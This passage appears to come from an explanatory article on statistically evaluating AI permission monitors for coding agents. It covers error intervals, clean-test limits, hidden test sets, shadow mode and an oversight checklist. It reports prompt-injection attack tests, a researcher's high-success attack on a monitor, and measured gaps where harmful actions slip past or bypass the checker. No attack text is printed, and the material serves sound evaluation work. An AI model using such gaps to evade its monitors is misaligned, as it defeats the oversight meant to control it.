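Auto mode missed 17% of those 52 actions, or about nine. A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance alone could have changed that figure. If someone repeated the test many times with new cases of the same kind, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true miss rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual formula for error bars works badly with fewer than a few hundred cases. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *r* in *n* cases, the Wilson interval is

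(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Nine misses in 52 give an interval from 9% to 30%. If the organisation's limit is 20%, this result can't show that the monitor meets it. With only 52 cases, the monitor would have to miss no more than four.

More cases narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Harmful cases | Misses | 95% interval |
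|---|---|---|
| 52 | 9 | 9% to 30% |
| 200 | 34 | 12% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 170 | 15% to 19% |
| 5,000 | 850 | 16% to 18% |

Measuring a rate *p* to within ±*d* takes about 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² cases. For a 17% miss rate, that is about 220 cases to measure it to within five percentage points and about 1,360 to within two. Halving *d* takes four times as many cases.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between the test set and real work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 81%, with an interval from 74% to 87%. The two intervals are far apart because the cases were of different kinds. According to ExecutiveGov, the US standards agency NIST has proposed statistical methods that separate accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of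 similar questions. A company needs to know the accuracy on its own population of requests, so it should draw many of its test cases from those requests.

### When a test finds no failures

The usual error bars shrink to nothing when a monitor makes no mistakes in a test, which wrongly suggests certainty. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. This result, called the *rule of three*, means that after *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If auto mode had missed none of the 52 actions, its true miss rate could still have been almost 6%.

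| To show that the failure rate is below | Clean, independent tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

When a test allows no failures, passing it can depend a good deal on luck. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) put robot skills through a 100-trial test in which a single safety abort meant failure. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% per trial would pass such a test 37% of the time.

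Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the limits of what clean test results can show about rare harms. A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but it hardly helps distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. Even 100,000 clean trials do little to distinguish a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 from half that rate. For harm that rare and serious, an organisation has to rely on other protection, such as a backup that the agent can't reach.

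Whether a test finds problems also depends on how hard the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that readers of any claim of "zero events" ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of a monitoring agent, with actions in place of patients.

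### 720 attempts in 72 scenarios

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested coding agents against malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Anthropic had commissioned the test but hadn't seen the 72 scenarios, each of which Trajectory Labs tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 42 of the 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex Auto-review.

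If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate against each Claude model below 0.4%. But an agent that resists an attack once will probably resist the same attack the next time, so the tenth attempt adds much less information than the first. Ten attempts whose results have a correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9*ρ*) independent attempts, by the same formula that made nine AI judges equivalent to about two.

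| Correlation between repeats | Independent tests | Success rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

Every attempt failed, so the results can't show which row is right. Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode gave the same verdict about 95% of the time when they repeated a run, which suggests that repeats add little, though the task agent's behaviour can also vary. They built 10,471 tests from 97 tasks and treated only the tasks as independent when calculating their intervals. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports an upper limit on the failure rate for a set of cases in which nothing went wrong: 4.95% if the cases were independent, and 11.29% if only the 25 tasks behind them were.

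The same caution applies to the comparison with Codex. The 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, and they were more common in browser tasks, which suggests some clustering. If the two systems differed on only five scenarios and were equally good overall, all five would favour the same system about 6% of the time. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

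A larger problem is that the test provides very little evidence about auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or in about two of 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. A monitor that did nothing would have scored nearly as well. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.83% under Auto-review, so the test provides more evidence about what Codex's sandbox and reviewer contributed. Kaur makes the general point that a test provides evidence only to the extent that safe and unsafe systems would get different results. Testers should therefore always run the task agent without the monitor as well.

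A fixed set of scenarios also can't represent real attackers, who keep changing their approach until something works. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published these results, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

### Cases the developer never sees

Fixing the failures in a test set raises a monitor's score on that set, whether or not the monitor has improved in general. Testing it on a second set, which someone else keeps and the developer never sees, avoids this problem. NIST now tests AI models in general on data that their developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

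Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode this way in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that got past the checker, along with recommendations. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tested the checker again on attacks it had withheld. The checker now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

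The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had seen, so it probably slightly understates the miss rate on unseen attacks. If the hidden attacks also started at 12%, the changes would have brought them to about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%), which would still be a real improvement. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks Apollo used, so nobody else can calculate a confidence interval. It also doesn't give false-block rates from before and after the changes, so the checker may have caught more attacks simply by blocking more of everything. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

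A hidden test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers see a score and try again, their choices fit that set a little better, so the tester needs a supply of new cases.

### Testing people and the agent together

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways human oversight can be effective: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it to do better than either could alone. A company should decide which of these it expects and test for that. It makes no sense to measure how well people spot errors if their only job is to take over when the monitor stops.

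The test needs many people if harmful cases are to be as rare in it as they are at work. Measuring a miss rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes roughly 385 harmful cases, which means 385 people if each gets one, as in Anthropic's study with paid testers. Giving 77 people five harmful cases each is cheaper, but one person's answers tend to be similar, and people become more alert once they have noticed a trap.

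When a person has to step in, response time matters as much as accuracy. Testers should time each response until the hazard is under control, and it is better to count how many people meet a set time limit than to report an average. If 59 independent drills in a row finish in time, testers can be 95% confident, again by the rule of three, that at least 95% of responses would.

### From shadow mode to limited authority

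In *shadow mode*, the monitor receives real actions and records what it would have done, but cannot block anything. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) places this stage after deliberate attacks by testers, because it shows how a system behaves on real work. People can then check the actions the monitor would have blocked to find out how much needed work it would have stopped. They can also compare its log with an independent record to find activity it did not cover. In an outside test by Ji and colleagues, more than a third of the actions that changed something never reached auto mode's checker.

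Shadow mode takes a long time to produce a good estimate of how often the monitor misses harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, 50,000 actions will contain only about 50 harmful ones. Shadow mode also can't show how the task agent or the user would have reacted to a block. After the first action the monitor would have blocked, the rest of the session no longer shows what would have happened with blocking turned on, so the first would-be block in each session is the most useful one.

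*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places a limited release after shadow mode, and full use only after the team has tested its monitoring and its procedure for returning to the old system. For a permission checker, the first release might be limited to one team, soft blocks and reversible actions. The company can then add one kind of action at a time. If users begin to switch the checker off or write rules to get around it, the company should find out why before giving the checker more authority.

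### Measuring during use

For Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues track how often the agent asks to leave the sandbox, how many requests the reviewer approves and rejects, how much delay the reviewer adds, and how often users override it. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A rising override rate could mean that the monitor has become worse or that people now override it out of habit, so somebody has to read a sample of the overrides and judge whether each was justified.

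Block rates have the same problem. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has about a 10% chance of containing a false block.

**Allowed actions.** The harmful actions a monitor misses are hard to find among all the actions it allowed. In the earlier example of 100,000 checked actions, the two-stage checker lets 17 harmful ones through. Someone who reads 1,000 allowed actions at random has only about a 16% chance of finding one or more of them. The first stage flagged about 8,100 actions that the second stage then released, and ten of the 17 are in that group. Reading 1,000 actions from that group would find one or two harmful ones on average. A smaller random sample of all allowed actions is still necessary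 because the first stage never flagged the other seven.

**Planted cases.** Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest for checking reviewers, can test the monitor and the people together. A planted case should do no harm if everyone misses it, so a company might use false prompts, as in Anthropic's study, or a decoy database containing nothing of value. Planted cases should vary, arrive by the same route as real requests and be rare enough that people don't expect them. Incident responders need a way to recognise a planted case before they shut down a live service. A team that catches 30 in a row could still be missing 10% of such cases, so a company usually has to collect results over months.

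Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when a new version of a monitor comes out or when the models being monitored become riskier. A new task agent is also a reason to retest an unchanged monitor, because the agent may propose different actions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) recommends running a new version alongside the old one on the same live inputs before letting the new one control anything.

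Testers comparing two versions should expect some verdicts to change by chance. About one in 20 changed when Sharma and colleagues repeated a run of auto mode. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 20 verdicts on harmful cases change and the versions are equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 in one direction and 5 in the other would occur about 4% of the time.

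### An acceptance checklist

Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight covers the task, the oversight and the process that connects them. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found by filling it in that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The checklist below adapts the template for a monitoring agent that can block or take over, and adds a row on changes; a "no" in any row is a reason to wait.

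| | Accept only if |
|---|---|
| **The task** | |
| Harm | A written list grades the possible harms and marks those that nobody can undo |
| Task agent | The file gives its version, tools, access and known failures |
| Users | They know what they may approve or override, and what they answer for |
| Organisation | Workloads and deadlines leave time for the checks |
| **The oversight** | |
| Error limits | The whole interval for each error rate is within a limit set before testing |
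| Monitoring agent | Tests included unseen cases, and the team has tried out what happens when it fails |
| Overseers | Named people have the authority, training and time to step in, and have caught planted cases |
| Independence | Someone outside the team that built or wants the system can suspend it |
| **The process** | |
| Monitoring | Someone regularly compares the monitor's log with a separate record |
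| Assessing risk | Someone reviews allowed actions as well as blocked ones |
| Deciding | Written rules say whose decision prevails and which cases go to a person |
| Intervening | Stopping, overriding and restoring all worked in timed drills |
| Changes | The file lists which changes require a retest, and who can halt use until it is done |
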